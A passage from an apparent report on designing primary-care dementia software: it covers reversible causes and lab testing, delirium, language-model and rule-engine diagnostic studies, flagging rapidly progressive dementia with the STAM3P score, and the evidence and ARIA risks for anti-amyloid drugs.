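According to the later figures, 90 of every 1,000 people with dementia have a condition that might be reversible, and about six of those 90 improve with treatment. The large drop in partial recovery was already visible in the review by Weytingh and colleagues, who found rates below 1% in the four most recent studies. They suggested that rates had fallen because researchers had moved from hospital wards to outpatient clinics and were diagnosing dementia more strictly. A confused inpatient with an infection is more likely to recover than someone who has been declining for two years.

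Individual clinics can report much higher figures. Samim, Arshad and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the Spectrum of Treatable Dementias*, classified 370 of 1,810 dementia patients (20.4%) at a specialist centre in Bengaluru, India, as having a reversible dementia. Their broad definition included people with a degenerative disease whose symptoms another illness had made worse. The centre also saw many patients with immune diseases and brain infections, and the average age of the reversible group was only 56.

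Of those 370 patients, 133 were alive and had follow-up results, and 42 of them improved on the Clinical Dementia Rating. That is 32% of the people followed but only 2.3% of all 1,810 dementia patients. Some of the patients lost to follow-up probably improved too, which would put the true share above 2.3%. About twice as many patients (85) reported feeling better, so relying on patients' own impressions would have roughly doubled the success rate.

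None of these studies took place in general practice, where the causes they looked for could be more or less common. Family doctors may already have corrected thyroid and B12 problems before referring patients, leaving fewer for the clinic to find, but rare immune and infectious causes are more concentrated in specialist centres. The studies also counted people with dementia, and a drug or deficiency may explain more of the impairment in milder cases.

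Low recovery rates are a reason to describe the blood panel accurately, not to omit it, since the panel is cheap and anaemia, kidney failure and thyroid disease need treatment anyway. Atri and colleagues prefer the term "cognitive lab panel" because they consider the common phrase about reversible causes of dementia misleading. *Seeking reversibility and treatability in dementia* (2003) warns that clinicians who concentrate on finding a reversible cause may neglect the help they can give people with irreversible disease. Software that lists six blood tests but nothing about carers, driving or planning encourages that mistake.

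### When an abnormal result is incidental

B12 deficiency and thyroid disease are common in older people, so many patients will have one of them alongside Alzheimer's disease by coincidence. If 10% of the older people in a practice have low B12, regardless of whether they have dementia, about ten of every 100 patients with Alzheimer's disease will have it too. Supplements will correct the level in all ten, but the Alzheimer's disease will continue.

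Atri and colleagues describe vitamin and hormone deficiencies as rarely the main cause of gradual decline but often an extra burden on an already diseased brain. They consider it highly unlikely that such a deficiency would imitate typical Alzheimer's disease. The clinician should treat the deficiency, repeat the cognitive test and keep considering other causes. Software can support this by recording "low B12, treat and retest" as a finding, but it should not replace the leading diagnosis with "B12 deficiency" because of one result.

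Large panels also produce abnormal results by chance. Laboratories usually set the normal range so that 95% of healthy people fall inside it. If a panel reports 20 independent values, a healthy person has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one result outside the range. The real figure is lower because many blood values rise and fall together, but one slightly abnormal result is still not unusual.

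Tests for rare diseases cause a bigger problem, because false positives far outnumber true ones. If one in 1,000 of the patients tested has the disease, a test with 95% specificity will wrongly flag about 50 people for each real case. Each of the 50 may then need a repeat test, a referral or a lumbar puncture, so Atri and colleagues advise against a "shotgun approach" to testing, which they call costly and potentially harmful.

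### Delirium, depression and medicines

Weytingh and colleagues found that the most frequent causes of reversible dementia were depression and drug effects, neither of which the standard blood panel detects. *Prevalence of treatable and reversible dementias* (Bello and Schultz, 2011) reported 37 potentially reversible cases among 193 people with dementia at a Brazilian neurology clinic. Head injury accounted for 15 and alcohol for 11, both of which a clinician finds mainly by asking. Only two patients had an underactive thyroid. Software that responds to "look for reversible causes" by only ordering laboratory tests will miss most reversible causes.

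**Delirium** is a disturbance of attention and thinking that develops over hours or days and tends to fluctuate. It is a medical emergency, and it often occurs in people who already have dementia. Blood and urine tests may reveal the trigger, such as an infection or dehydration, but the diagnosis depends on an examination and on someone who can describe how the patient was last week. A quiet, drowsy form is easily mistaken for depression. The software therefore has to check for sudden change before it recommends a routine work-up, because a patient with delirium should not wait for an outpatient MRI.

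Language models can recognise some cases of delirium from a written description. *ChatGPT-4o in delirium recognition* (Alpay, Avci and colleagues, 2026) used 20 published case reports of delirium in older people, rewritten as short vignettes without the word "delirium". ChatGPT-4o was asked for three possible diagnoses and a final one. When each case had a new conversation, it included delirium among the three in 14 cases (70%) in both runs of the test. When all the cases shared a single conversation, the figure was 18 (90%).

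The higher figure is probably misleading. Every patient in the study had delirium, so a model that had just read several cases could have carried the diagnosis over to the next. For the same reason, a program that always answered "delirium" would have scored 100%, and the researchers could not measure false alarms.

The 70% may understate the model's accuracy, because the researchers accepted only the word "delirium". In four of the six missed cases, ChatGPT-4o had suggested an encephalopathy, a term that doctors often use for much the same state, and linked it to a cause such as sepsis or lithium. Those answers would still have led to urgent treatment. One of the other two misses is more worrying, because the model attributed the patient's delirium to Parkinson's disease dementia. A clinician who accepted that answer would have treated an emergency as a chronic disease. The researchers ran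 the test in July 2025, and several generations of models have since replaced the one they used. The cases came from published reports, which are more complete than a general practice note.

**Depression** often appears before memory problems in a progressive disease. Atri and colleagues cite a study of nearly 2,000 people who were cognitively normal at first and later developed MCI or dementia. More than half had depression or irritability before their thinking declined. A high score on a depression questionnaire is a reason to treat the depression and repeat the cognitive test later, but it does not rule out Alzheimer's disease.

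**Medicines** need to be reviewed with the patient or a relative, ideally with the packets in front of them. A rule engine can easily check a medication list for drugs that impair cognition and add up the effects of several weak ones. Judging whether a patient can do without a drug is harder. Alpay and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4o did well at applying structured criteria for stopping medicines but was less accurate at the stages that needed complex reasoning.

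### The Linus Health decision tree

The Linus Health system turns test results into recommendations using a decision tree, which starts from the patient's green, yellow or red tier on the tablet test.

Patients in the green tier get lifestyle advice and a date for another test. In the yellow and red tiers, the next step depends on whether the patient could repeat all three words at the start. If not, the next question is about hearing. The decision tree then prompts the clinician to check for reversible causes. Depending on the answers, the patient is retested after 3, 6 or 12 months or starts a diagnostic work-up. A second set of rules gives advice for particular patterns, such as poor verbal memory, or drawing movements that suggest tremor or parkinsonism (slowness and stiffness like those of Parkinson's disease).

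Jannati and colleagues published a study of this advice in June 2026. Five academic neurologists who specialise in cognitive disorders rated the recommendations in 21 anonymised patient reports, along with nine parts of the decision tree. The researchers drew the reports from 912 that clinics had produced in routine use, and made sure each type of recommendation appeared at least three times. Ratings ran from 1 to 9, and a median of 7 or more counted as appropriate.

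The overall pathway and all the yellow and red branches, which make up seven of the tree's nine parts, had median scores of 7 to 8. The green pathway, for people at low risk, scored 6, and a preliminary pathway for anti-amyloid treatment scored 5. All the individual recommendations on cognitive impairment reached 7, but those on parkinsonism, tremor and suspected damage to the brain's acetylcholine system scored 5 to 5.5.

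Some of the neurologists objected to over-testing under one rule, which recommended a work-up for a movement disorder solely because of unusual pen movements on a clock drawing. Linus Health has since changed the rule so that the clinician first does a basic examination of movement and considers a referral only if the result is abnormal. The original rule would have recommended the unnecessary work-up every time the pattern appeared, in every clinic that used the product.

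Agreement between the neurologists was weak. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings have little in common. For the average rating of the five-member panel, the median coefficient was 0.25 for individual recommendations and 0.61 for all the advice on one patient. The second figure counts as moderate, but for a single neurologist's ratings of all the advice on one patient it was only 0.24. The coefficient also falls when nearly all ratings are high, because there is little variation to agree about, so a low value does not prove that the neurologists disliked the advice. But with agreement this low, a different five neurologists might have produced noticeably different medians, especially as one of these five consistently gave lower scores than the others.

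Linus Health ran the study of its own product. It paid the neurologists for their time, and they knew whose system they were rating, but they had no other financial tie to the company. They gave their ratings in June 2023, three years before publication. The company has since replaced the anti-amyloid pathway and reworded other advice, and the panel has not rated the new versions. No primary care clinicians took part, although they are the intended users.

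The ratings also measure only whether specialists consider the advice sensible, not whether patients get a correct diagnosis sooner, have fewer needless tests or feel better. Because neurologists rate only the recommendations a report contains, a missing thyroid test would lower the score only if the neurologist noticed the omission and marked down another recommendation because of it.

### Fixed rules or a language model

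Neither the Linus Health study nor the delirium pilot compared a rule engine with a language model on the same patients, so any comparison has to start from how each works.

A rule engine will recommend a thyroid test for every patient who meets its conditions, however busy the clinic is, but it will miss anything it has no rule for. For example, if a letter mentions that a patient repaired old batteries for 30 years, a system without a rule for lead exposure won't flag it. A language model may connect the patient's work to lead exposure. In some of Shea and Ma's Hong Kong cases, GPT-4's other suggestions or recommended tests could have made up for a wrong first diagnosis.

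The language model is less dependable on the routine items. The two separate sessions in the delirium pilot had the same overall score, but their reported agreement implies that they differed on two of the 20 cases. A model that lists eight sensible tests for one patient may leave out B12 for the next. Given the single-conversation result, software should also start a new session for each patient so that details of one case cannot influence another.

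Rule-based systems and language models can both recommend too many tests. Each rule applies separately, so a patient with five mild abnormalities may trigger five sets of tests that no clinician would order together. A language model asked for a thorough work-up can easily produce a long list, since every test is defensible on its own. Requiring a reason and a possible change of treatment for each test would help with both, provided that a rule or a clinician then removes the tests that don't meet this requirement.

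Rules also go out of date without any visible sign. To update its anti-amyloid pathway, Linus Health had to rewrite the steps, and it still has to have experts rate them again. Developers can at least label each rule with a date and a source. A language model, however, is trained on guidelines from many countries and decades, so it could combine the old American list of two tests with the Brazilian advice on syphilis. Developers can put the current local guideline in the prompt, but they still need to check that the answers follow it.

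Fixed rules should set the first-tier tests and block duplicates, while the language model searches the notes for clues that justify further tests. The clinician would then always see the standard panel, with the model's additions listed separately, each beside the relevant sentence from the record.

### Tests for Mrs A

Mrs A's clinician should first ask whether she has suddenly become worse or drowsy in recent days. A steady decline over 14 months would make delirium unlikely as the main explanation, though she could have developed it on top of another condition.

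The clinician can review her oxybutynin next, without waiting for test results. The clinician confirms that she takes it and asks when she started, whether it helps her bladder, and whether she buys other medicines with similar effects, such as some sleeping tablets. If she can stop oxybutynin or switch to a drug that does not block acetylcholine, she should repeat the MoCA once the effect has worn off. A higher score would suggest that the drug was contributing to her cognitive problems, although people also tend to do better on a test they have taken before.

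The Linus Health tree might not directly prompt the clinician to consider her oxybutynin. Medicines are not among the seven factors in its questionnaire's dementia risk score, so the clinician would have to identify the drug when checking for reversible causes. If her clock drawing triggered the warning about the acetylcholine system, oxybutynin would be one possible reason.

The clinician should properly assess her low mood at the same visit. If she starts an antidepressant, it should not be one that blocks acetylcholine, because that would undo the benefit of stopping oxybutynin. Depression should not be left untreated just because treating it while changing her bladder medicine will make it harder to tell which change helped.

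She needs the first-tier blood panel. She may already have recent kidney results and a blood count, because doctors usually monitor both in people who take apixaban, and the software should check for them before it orders more. She should have HIV, syphilis and Lyme tests only if there is a reason in her history. She needs a sleep study only if she or someone close to her reports loud snoring, pauses in breathing or marked daytime sleepiness.

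An MRI scan without contrast is reasonable if testing confirms that she is impaired. It could show unrecorded strokes or small bleeds. Small bleeds would matter even if she never considers an anti-amyloid antibody, because they affect the balance of risks and benefits of apixaban. Any change to that drug is a decision for her clinician, who has to weigh the risk of a stroke.

If the panel shows low B12 and everything else is normal, her clinician should treat the deficiency, still review the oxybutynin, and book another cognitive test. If her score is still 21 afterwards, Alzheimer's disease becomes a more likely diagnosis.

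## Flagging rapidly progressive dementia

The work-up proposed for Mrs A takes weeks, and her repeat cognitive test may be months away. Patients with rapidly progressive dementia (RPD) cannot wait that long, because they can go from holding a job to needing help with washing in a couple of months. The flag is meant to get them to a hospital neurologist before anyone knows the cause.

### Why speed matters

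The most important treatable cause is autoimmune encephalitis, in which the immune system attacks the brain. Drugs that suppress the immune response often help. *Autoimmune Encephalitis Is the Most Common Treatment-Responsive Cause of Rapidly Progressive Dementia* (van Steenhoven, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a Dutch study. Of 67 patients with autoimmune encephalitis or another inflammatory brain disease who had immunotherapy and two years of follow-up, 59 (88%) improved. Nearly all patients with these diseases received treatment, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

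Delaying immunotherapy appears to do harm. *Autoimmune Encephalitis as Treatment-Responsive Cause of Rapidly Progressive Dementia* (van Steenhoven, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of patients with no detectable antibodies, in which those who waited a month or more for treatment tended to do worse.

No treatment stops Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and according to *CJD mimics and chameleons*, about 90% of patients go from normal function to death in under a year. A prompt diagnosis still gives the family time to plan and lets the patient join a drug trial, but diagnosis is often delayed. *Case Report*, a review of Creutzfeldt-Jakob diagnoses that went wrong, found 31 published cases with delays of one to 18 months. Doctors had first suspected other conditions, including psychiatric illness, stroke, epilepsy and parkinsonism. In *Caregiver Experiences Navigating the Diagnostic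 Journey in a Rapidly Progressing Dementia*, some relatives felt that clinicians showed too little urgency, and one considered calling an ambulance just to get the patient to a hospital that would do an MRI.

### The definition as an alarm

Mayo Clinic's *New Mayo-led study establishes practical definition for rapidly progressive dementia* sums up the definition as "1-in-1 or 2-in-2," meaning a Clinical Dementia Rating of at least 1 (mild dementia) within one year or at least 2 (moderate dementia) within two. A clinician can apply the rule from the history alone.

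The rule can confirm RPD early but can only exclude it late. A patient who loses independence in week seven meets the definition then, but one who is declining and still coping in month four may not meet it until month twelve. Waiting to find out could use up the time in which treatment works best. The first symptom, such as tiredness or poor concentration, is also often too vague to date.

A second weakness is that the definition of rapidly progressive dementia (RPD) can exclude patients with treatable conditions. *Rapid Identification of Patients with Rapidly Progressive Dementia* (Piura, Tipton and colleagues, 2025), a study from Mayo Clinic in Florida and Washington University in St. Louis, followed 248 patients whose doctors suspected RPD. Of these, 187 met the definition. The other 61 did not decline far enough or fast enough, but many had treatable conditions. Autoimmune or inflammatory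 disease accounted for 43% of this group, compared with 29% of those with RPD, although that difference could be due to chance. Another 34% had psychiatric, toxic, metabolic or other causes, including tumours, compared with 17% of those with RPD. Some of the 61 may not have met the definition because they were treated in time.

After adjusting for age, the researchers found that the odds of true RPD were 2.8 times as high in patients with hallucinations as in those without. High protein and a normal white cell count in the spinal fluid also pointed to true RPD. Marked brain shrinkage and loss of sight from damage to the visual cortex occurred only in the true RPD group, but in just 15% and 8% of patients, respectively.

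These features predict which patients will keep declining, not which patients need help soonest. A normal white cell count makes continued decline more likely, while a raised count suggests inflammation that doctors may be able to treat. A model trained only to predict true RPD could therefore give low scores to some of the patients who would benefit most from treatment. A primary care tool should flag suspected rapid decline before it is confirmed.

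### What referred patients turn out to have

The Dutch researchers screened 286 patients with suspected rapidly progressive dementia between December 2019 and December 2024, and 147 developed dementia within a year of their first symptom. Of these, 95 (65%) had a potentially treatment-responsive cause, which was autoimmune encephalitis in 58 cases. The researchers classified each disease by what the literature says about its treatment, whether or not the individual patient recovered.

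General practitioners, geriatricians and neurologists had referred all of these patients to two academic centres or asked one of the centres for advice. That centre, Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, is the national referral centre for neuroinflammation, so it attracts autoimmune cases. Van Steenhoven and colleagues also think many typical Creutzfeldt-Jakob cases were probably never referred.

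The table compares the Dutch patients with two US groups. One is the Mayo and Washington University cohort reported in *Early Recognition of Treatment‐Responsive Rapidly Progressive Dementia* (van Steenhoven, Satyadev and colleagues, 2026). The other is the group of NACC research participants whose records met the definition, reported in *Rapidly progressive dementia* (Satyadev, Tipton and colleagues, 2025).

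| Cause | Dutch referrals (147) | US referrals (155) | NACC participants (836) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoimmune encephalitis | 39% | 33% | Not listed separately |
| Alzheimer's disease and other neurodegenerative dementias | 14% | 22% | 81% |
| Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease | 12% | 16% | 9% |
| Vascular disease | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| All other causes | 29% | 24% | 8%, including any autoimmune encephalitis |

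The same definition therefore picks out mostly treatable disease in one setting and mostly Alzheimer's disease in another. General practice could resemble either setting, and *CJD mimics and chameleons* notes that there are no population studies of RPD to show which.

The Dutch study excluded patients with obvious structural damage, such as a tumour or a subdural haematoma (a bleed between the brain and the skull), and those with delirium from an evident cause such as infection. Primary care clinicians will also see these conditions, many of which are treatable emergencies, so a flag in general practice has to detect them.

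### The STAM3P score

US researchers designed the STAM3P score to identify which patients with RPD are likely to have a treatable cause. It gives one point for each of seven features, which the letters in its name stand for, including three that begin with M. The 2026 version adds an eighth feature, dementia within three months of the first symptom.

| Item | What earns the point | Available at a first primary care visit? |
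|---|---|---|
| **S**eizures | Any seizure by the time of assessment | Yes, from the history, though subtle seizures are easy to miss |
| **T**umour | A tumour linked to the brain disease | Only if doctors have already found it |
| **A**ge | Onset before about 50 | Yes |
| **M**ania | Abnormally elevated or irritable mood with excess energy | Yes |
| **M**RI | Changes that suggest autoimmune encephalitis | No, needs a brain scan |
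| **M**ovement disorder | Abnormal movements, such as jerks or parkinsonism | Yes, from an examination |
| **P**leocytosis | At least 10 white cells per cubic millimetre of spinal fluid | No, needs a lumbar puncture |
| Added in 2026 | Dementia within three months | Yes, if someone can date the onset |

Van Steenhoven, Satyadev and colleagues tested both versions on the Dutch and US referral cohorts, 302 patients in all. The table shows how well the modified score detected a treatable cause.

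| Features present | Sensitivity, Dutch | Sensitivity, US | Specificity, both cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 96% | 97% | 39% (Dutch 37%, US 41%) |
| 2 or more | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 or more | 34% | 44% | 98% |

At the lowest cut-off, the new item caught seven more of the 181 treatable patients but wrongly flagged 23 more of the other 121. The researchers consider this acceptable because a missed treatable case can be fatal. The new item did not clearly improve how well the score ranks patients, as the AUROC rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, which could be chance. The researchers tested the new score in the same two cohorts they had used to check that the three-month item was useful, so the score still needs testing on new patients.

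Three or more features may justify starting immunotherapy before all the results are back, but hospital specialists should make that decision, and they first have to consider infections and lymphoma. Even among the 73 patients with three or more features, three had Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

A score of zero should not cancel an urgent referral. Of the 54 patients who scored zero, seven had a treatable cause. A zero is even weaker evidence in primary care, because two of the eight items cannot be scored until the patient has had a scan and a lumbar puncture, and the published figures are for the full score.

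The score also cannot identify which patients have RPD. Everyone in both cohorts already had it, so the 39% specificity applies only to people with untreatable RPD. Nobody has measured how often patients with typical, slowly progressing Alzheimer's disease would get a point for a tremor or a past seizure.

### What a primary care flag can use

A flag for a first visit has to rely on what the patient and family can describe and what the clinician can see.

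The onset date works better as a range than as a single day. The software can ask when someone last saw the patient managing normally, and what first seemed wrong. If the earliest and latest plausible dates lead to different answers, the software should keep the flag and tell the clinician why.

Loss of function is the best measure of the pace of decline, because families can often date it. The software could ask what the patient did without help three months ago and cannot do now. In the Dutch cohort, patients with treatable causes reached dementia a median of eight weeks after onset, compared with 22 weeks for the others, so a very fast decline gives some reason to hope that the cause is treatable. Laurentiev, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Functional Status Impairment in People Living With Dementia* that clinicians often record daily function only in free text, which a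 rule engine that reads coded entries would miss.

Seizures were the clearest early difference between autoimmune encephalitis and other causes, affecting 34% of patients at first presentation compared with 10%. But doctors initially missed them in five of the 20 autoimmune patients who had them. Nine of the 20 had only focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain and may amount to goosebumps, a blank moment or a twitch of the face and arm. Asking about brief spells that look the same each time is therefore better than asking "Has he had a fit?" More than five spells a day should make doctors suspect anti-LGI1 encephalitis, which a blood test can detect and which was the most common autoimmune type in the Dutch study.

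**Movement signs** include sudden jerks, tremor, stiffness and unsteady walking. Among the Dutch patients who developed a movement disorder, 80% of those with autoimmune encephalitis did so within three months of onset, while 75% of those with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease did so later. Early jerking is therefore not a reason to assume that the disease is untreatable.

**Psychiatric change** helps raise suspicion but does little to identify the cause. Psychiatric symptoms affected 41% of the Dutch patients with autoimmune encephalitis and 33% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The score includes mania, but only three of the 147 patients had it. The main danger is a premature psychiatric diagnosis. In *Sporadic Creutzfeldt–Jakob Disease in the young (50 and below)*, a review of UK surveillance data, 37% of the younger patients had psychiatric or behavioural symptoms first,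 compared with 22% of older patients.

Low sodium on a routine blood test can also point to autoimmune encephalitis. Sodium was low in 36% of the Dutch patients with the condition and 17% of the others. Low sodium can cause confusion by itself, but the software should not treat it as a complete explanation.

A tool should still flag patients who are older or whose decline is somewhat slower. Gortari, Rosero and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Progressive Dementia*, studied 70 patients at a Buenos Aires hospital whose first tests had not identified the cause. Being over 65 suggested a neurodegenerative disease, but with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 75%, so about a quarter of the patients with other causes, many of them treatable, were also over 65.

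### How many flags would be right

RPD is rare, which limits the positive predictive value of any flag. Mayo Clinic's *Rapidly progressive dementia* (2026) puts it at 3% to 4% of dementia cases. If 5% of the patients a practice assesses have dementia, and 4% of those have RPD, then 0.2% of assessed patients have RPD. The table shows positive predictive values calculated from illustrative figures, for 10,000 assessed patients and a flag with 90% sensitivity. The last row uses the average dementia prevalence in the Cochrane review, 21%, which makes the prevalence of RPD about 0.8%.

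| Prevalence of RPD | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 0.2% | 99% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.8% | 95% | 72 | 496 | 13% |

In the first row, a practice that assesses 100 patients a year would see about five flags a year and one real case every five years. For each patient the flag correctly identifies, it raises about 28 false alarms.

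Whether that is acceptable depends on what clinicians do in response to a flag. If they make a ten-minute call to a relative about dates, daily function and odd spells, the practice spends about five hours on calls for each case it finds. That seems reasonable when the case may be treatable encephalitis. It would not be reasonable to send all 517 flagged patients to hospital for an MRI scan and a lumbar puncture. Even if a flag leads only to a call, clinicians who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss the flags.

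A two-stage flag, with a call before any urgent referral, would work better. Suppose the call keeps 90% of the real cases and clears 90% of the false alarms. About 66 patients would remain, 16 of them with RPD, so roughly one urgent referral in four would be right. The call would wrongly clear about two real cases, in addition to the two the initial flag missed. These patients need a clear instruction to come back if they get worse, and the software should compare their function again within weeks.

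### AI systems tested so far

No published study appears to have tested an AI flag for rapidly progressive dementia in primary care. The closest studies either used hospital patients or addressed a different problem with a similar name.

*The potential of DeepSeek for AI-aided diagnosis of antibody-positive autoimmune encephalitis* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on the records of 100 patients from a Shanghai hospital, with antibody results and any mention of immunotherapy removed. Given only the history, the model ranked autoimmune encephalitis first in 37% of cases and mentioned it somewhere in 55%. Adding MRI and EEG descriptions, and then spinal fluid results, raised these figures to 48% and 65%, but the increases could be due to chance.

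The model did worst on anti-LGI1 encephalitis, which it mentioned in only a third of cases even with all available results. It did best when the clues were obvious, mentioning autoimmune encephalitis in 96% of patients with epilepsy and 56% of the rest. The patients were 45 years old on average, and only a quarter had a cognitive disorder, so few resembled an older person with suspected dementia. Every patient had the disease, so the study could not measure false alarms. Current models would probably score higher than this one from December 2024, but at a prevalence of 0.2% the false alarm rate matters more than anything the study measured.

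Other systems are designed for an even later stage of diagnosis. *Differential Diagnosis of Infectious Versus Autoimmune Encephalitis Using Artificial Intelligence-Based Modeling* (Petrosian, Giedraitienė and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that distinguishes infectious from autoimmune encephalitis in people who already have one or the other. In *Detection of antibodies in suspected autoimmune encephalitis diseases using machine learning*, Musigmann, Spiekers and colleagues (2025) used MRI scans to predict which of 98 encephalitis patients had antibodies. Xue and colleagues' classifier has an output for prion disease but was trained on few cases.

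"Rapid progression" can also mean unusually fast decline in people who already have a diagnosis. *AutoRADP* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records to predict which people with diagnosed dementia would lose at least three points a year on the MMSE or MoCA. Of the patients with MMSE scores, 18% declined that fast. *Deep learning to predict rapid progression of Alzheimer's disease* applied the term to the fastest-declining 10% of patients in drug trials. These predictions could help with planning care or running trials, but high accuracy on them is no evidence that a program would recognise encephalitis in an undiagnosed patient.

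### Mr B

Mr B, an invented patient, is a 66-year-old bookkeeper. Seven weeks ago he closed the month's accounts without a mistake. Now his wife has to help him dress, because he puts his clothes on in the wrong order. The practice's record contains one earlier entry, "forgets names", from 18 months ago.

Software that took this entry as the onset could miss a rapid decline, as with the old note in Mrs A's record. A separate trigger for recent loss of function avoids this problem, because the software should flag a patient who goes from skilled work to needing help with dressing in seven weeks, regardless of any entry about names.

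The clinician then checks for other emergencies. Weakness on one side could mean a stroke, a recent fall could have caused a subdural haematoma, and drowsiness or confusion that comes and goes could be signs of delirium. Any of these would also need hospital assessment that day. If none explains the patient's decline, he already meets the definition of RPD, and the clinician has no reason to wait.

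The patient has one point on the modified score, for dementia within three months. When the clinician asks about brief spells, his wife remembers that his face and right arm jerk together for a few seconds, perhaps ten times a day, which she had attributed to nerves. If these are seizures, he has a second point and a pattern typical of anti-LGI1 encephalitis. In the two referral cohorts, 140 of the 160 patients with two or more points had a treatable cause. That proportion may not hold in general practice, but it is high enough to justify a telephone call.

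The software should therefore prompt the clinician to speak to the on-call neurologist the same day, and draft a summary with the dates, the lost abilities and a description of the jerks. The hospital can arrange the MRI scan, lumbar puncture, EEG and antibody tests. A routine memory clinic referral would be a serious mistake, because the Royal College of Psychiatrists reported a median wait of 137 days, almost three times as long as Mr B's whole illness.

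Without the jerks he would score only one point, but the advice should stay the same. Eight of the 11 Dutch patients with autoimmune encephalitis and no detectable antibodies came to doctors with only cognitive symptoms.

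## Flagging possible eligibility for disease-modifying therapy

The software has to flag Mr B within hours. Patients possibly eligible for lecanemab or donanemab decline more slowly, but they also need to be flagged in time, because the drugs are only for people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. Most patients with cognitive symptoms will not qualify, and the drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. How readily software should flag a patient depends partly on how much the drugs help, which experts still dispute.

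### What the drugs achieve

Lecanemab binds mainly to protofibrils, which are small soluble clumps of amyloid, and donanemab binds to amyloid plaques. Immune cells then clear the amyloid. Neither drug restores lost abilities, so treatment is successful if it slows decline.

In the main lecanemab trial, Clarity AD, treated patients declined about 27% less than the placebo group over 18 months, according to *Machine Learning and Multimodal Biomarker Discovery in Alzheimer’s Disease*. On the CDR Sum of Boxes, which adds the six ratings of the Clinical Dementia Rating into a score from 0 to 18, the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the treated group by 1.21, a difference of 0.45. If decline is steady, treated patients had declined about as much at 18 months as the placebo group had at 13 months, a delay of roughly five months.

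The main donanemab trial, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, had 1,736 participants and measured decline on a different scale, which runs from 0 to 144. Over 76 weeks, the treated group lost 10.2 points and the placebo group lost 13.1, so decline was 22% slower with treatment. Among people with low or medium levels of tau in the brain, decline was 35% slower.

### The dispute over benefit

Cochrane's April 2026 review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants. Cochrane judged the antibodies' effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months to be trivial, and their effect on everyday function to be small at best.

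Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the review. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, argue that pooling these drugs with lecanemab and donanemab diluted any real effect, because several of the older antibodies never removed much amyloid. They also criticise the review for not analysing patients with low tau separately.

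The Cochrane reviewers replied that they had also analysed each of the seven antibodies separately, and that the average effect of each fell below the accepted thresholds for a meaningful difference. This answers much of the objection about pooling. The letter's own example of a meaningful change is one point on the Sum of Boxes, and lecanemab's effect was less than half of that. Supporters of the drugs can still argue that such thresholds describe a change in one person, and that a smaller average difference is worthwhile if it keeps growing.

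Both sides agree that 18 months may be too short to show such growth. The strongest long-term claims come from results that Eisai and Biogen, the companies behind lecanemab, released in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) reports a gap of 2.05 points on the Sum of Boxes after five years. The comparison group came from the ADNI research cohort rather than the trial's placebo group, whose members could switch to lecanemab after 18 months.

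The second result comes from LEADER, a study of patient records at 13 US clinics. Over three years, treated patients had a 76% lower rate of progression to moderate or severe dementia than a weighted ADNI group. *Real-World Lecanemab Outcomes in Alzheimer Disease, Reported at 3 Years* (Walters, 2026) traces the figures to a press release of 18 November. The treated group included only people who had received at least seven infusions, which takes about three months. This excluded anyone who stopped earlier because of side effects or rapid decline, which makes the drug look better. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Morbus Alzheimer* (2026) notes that the researchers have not yet published either set of results in a journal.

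The donanemab extension has similar weaknesses. *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease* points out that the researchers set no hypothesis about disease modification in advance and reported the analyses as exploratory. But *Further data to address the Alzheimer's coverage with evidence development questions* takes the extension as evidence of benefit that lasts even after treatment ends.

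Clearing more amyloid also does not prove that a patient benefits more. Pang, Brothers and colleagues (2026) found in *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies* that people who cleared their amyloid on aducanumab, an earlier antibody, declined less than those who did not. But the two groups may have differed from the start, and later decline varied widely even among people who had cleared their amyloid.

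Financial interests may also influence the argument. The manufacturers funded all 17 trials, and several signatories of the letter declare payments from them, while the Cochrane reviewers declare no commercial interests. The trials provide good evidence of a small average effect at 18 months, but there is no randomised evidence yet that the gap between the treatment and control groups keeps widening after that.

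A flag should therefore tell the clinician that a patient may qualify for the drug, without implying that she should take it. Whether she can get it also depends on where she lives. Rosenberg, Rennie and colleagues (2026) note in *Real‐World Patient Eligibility for Alzheimer's Disease Anti‐Amyloid Therapy* that agencies in Sweden, France and the UK have advised against using the drugs in public healthcare.

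### ARIA

The main safety risk is amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which appear on MRI. ARIA-E is swelling or fluid in the brain, and ARIA-H is bleeding, usually as microbleeds. Amyloid also collects in the walls of blood vessels, and removing it can make the vessels leak.

In Clarity AD, 12.6% of patients on lecanemab had ARIA-E, compared with 1.7% on placebo, and 17.3% had ARIA-H, compared with 9.0%. Symptoms, which can include headache, confusion and seizures, occurred in 2.8% of treated patients. ARIA-E was more common in the donanemab trial, at 24%, and three participants died after serious ARIA. Raising the donanemab dose more slowly has since reduced the risk of ARIA-E, and the approved labelling now includes this schedule.

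ARIA rates look lower in ordinary practice than in trials. Van Weehaeghe and colleagues report ARIA of any kind in roughly 7% to 22% of patients across published clinic cohorts, with symptoms in 1% to 6%. In LEADER, 6.6% of patients had ARIA-E. That figure is probably too low for new patients, because swelling is most common in the first few months and the study left out people who had stopped treatment by then. Clinics may also choose healthier patients or scan them less often than trials do.

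Risk depends heavily on the ε4 variant of the APOE gene, which also raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In Clarity AD, ARIA-E affected about 5% of people with no copy of ε4, 11% of those with one copy and 33% of those with two.

### The eligibility sequence

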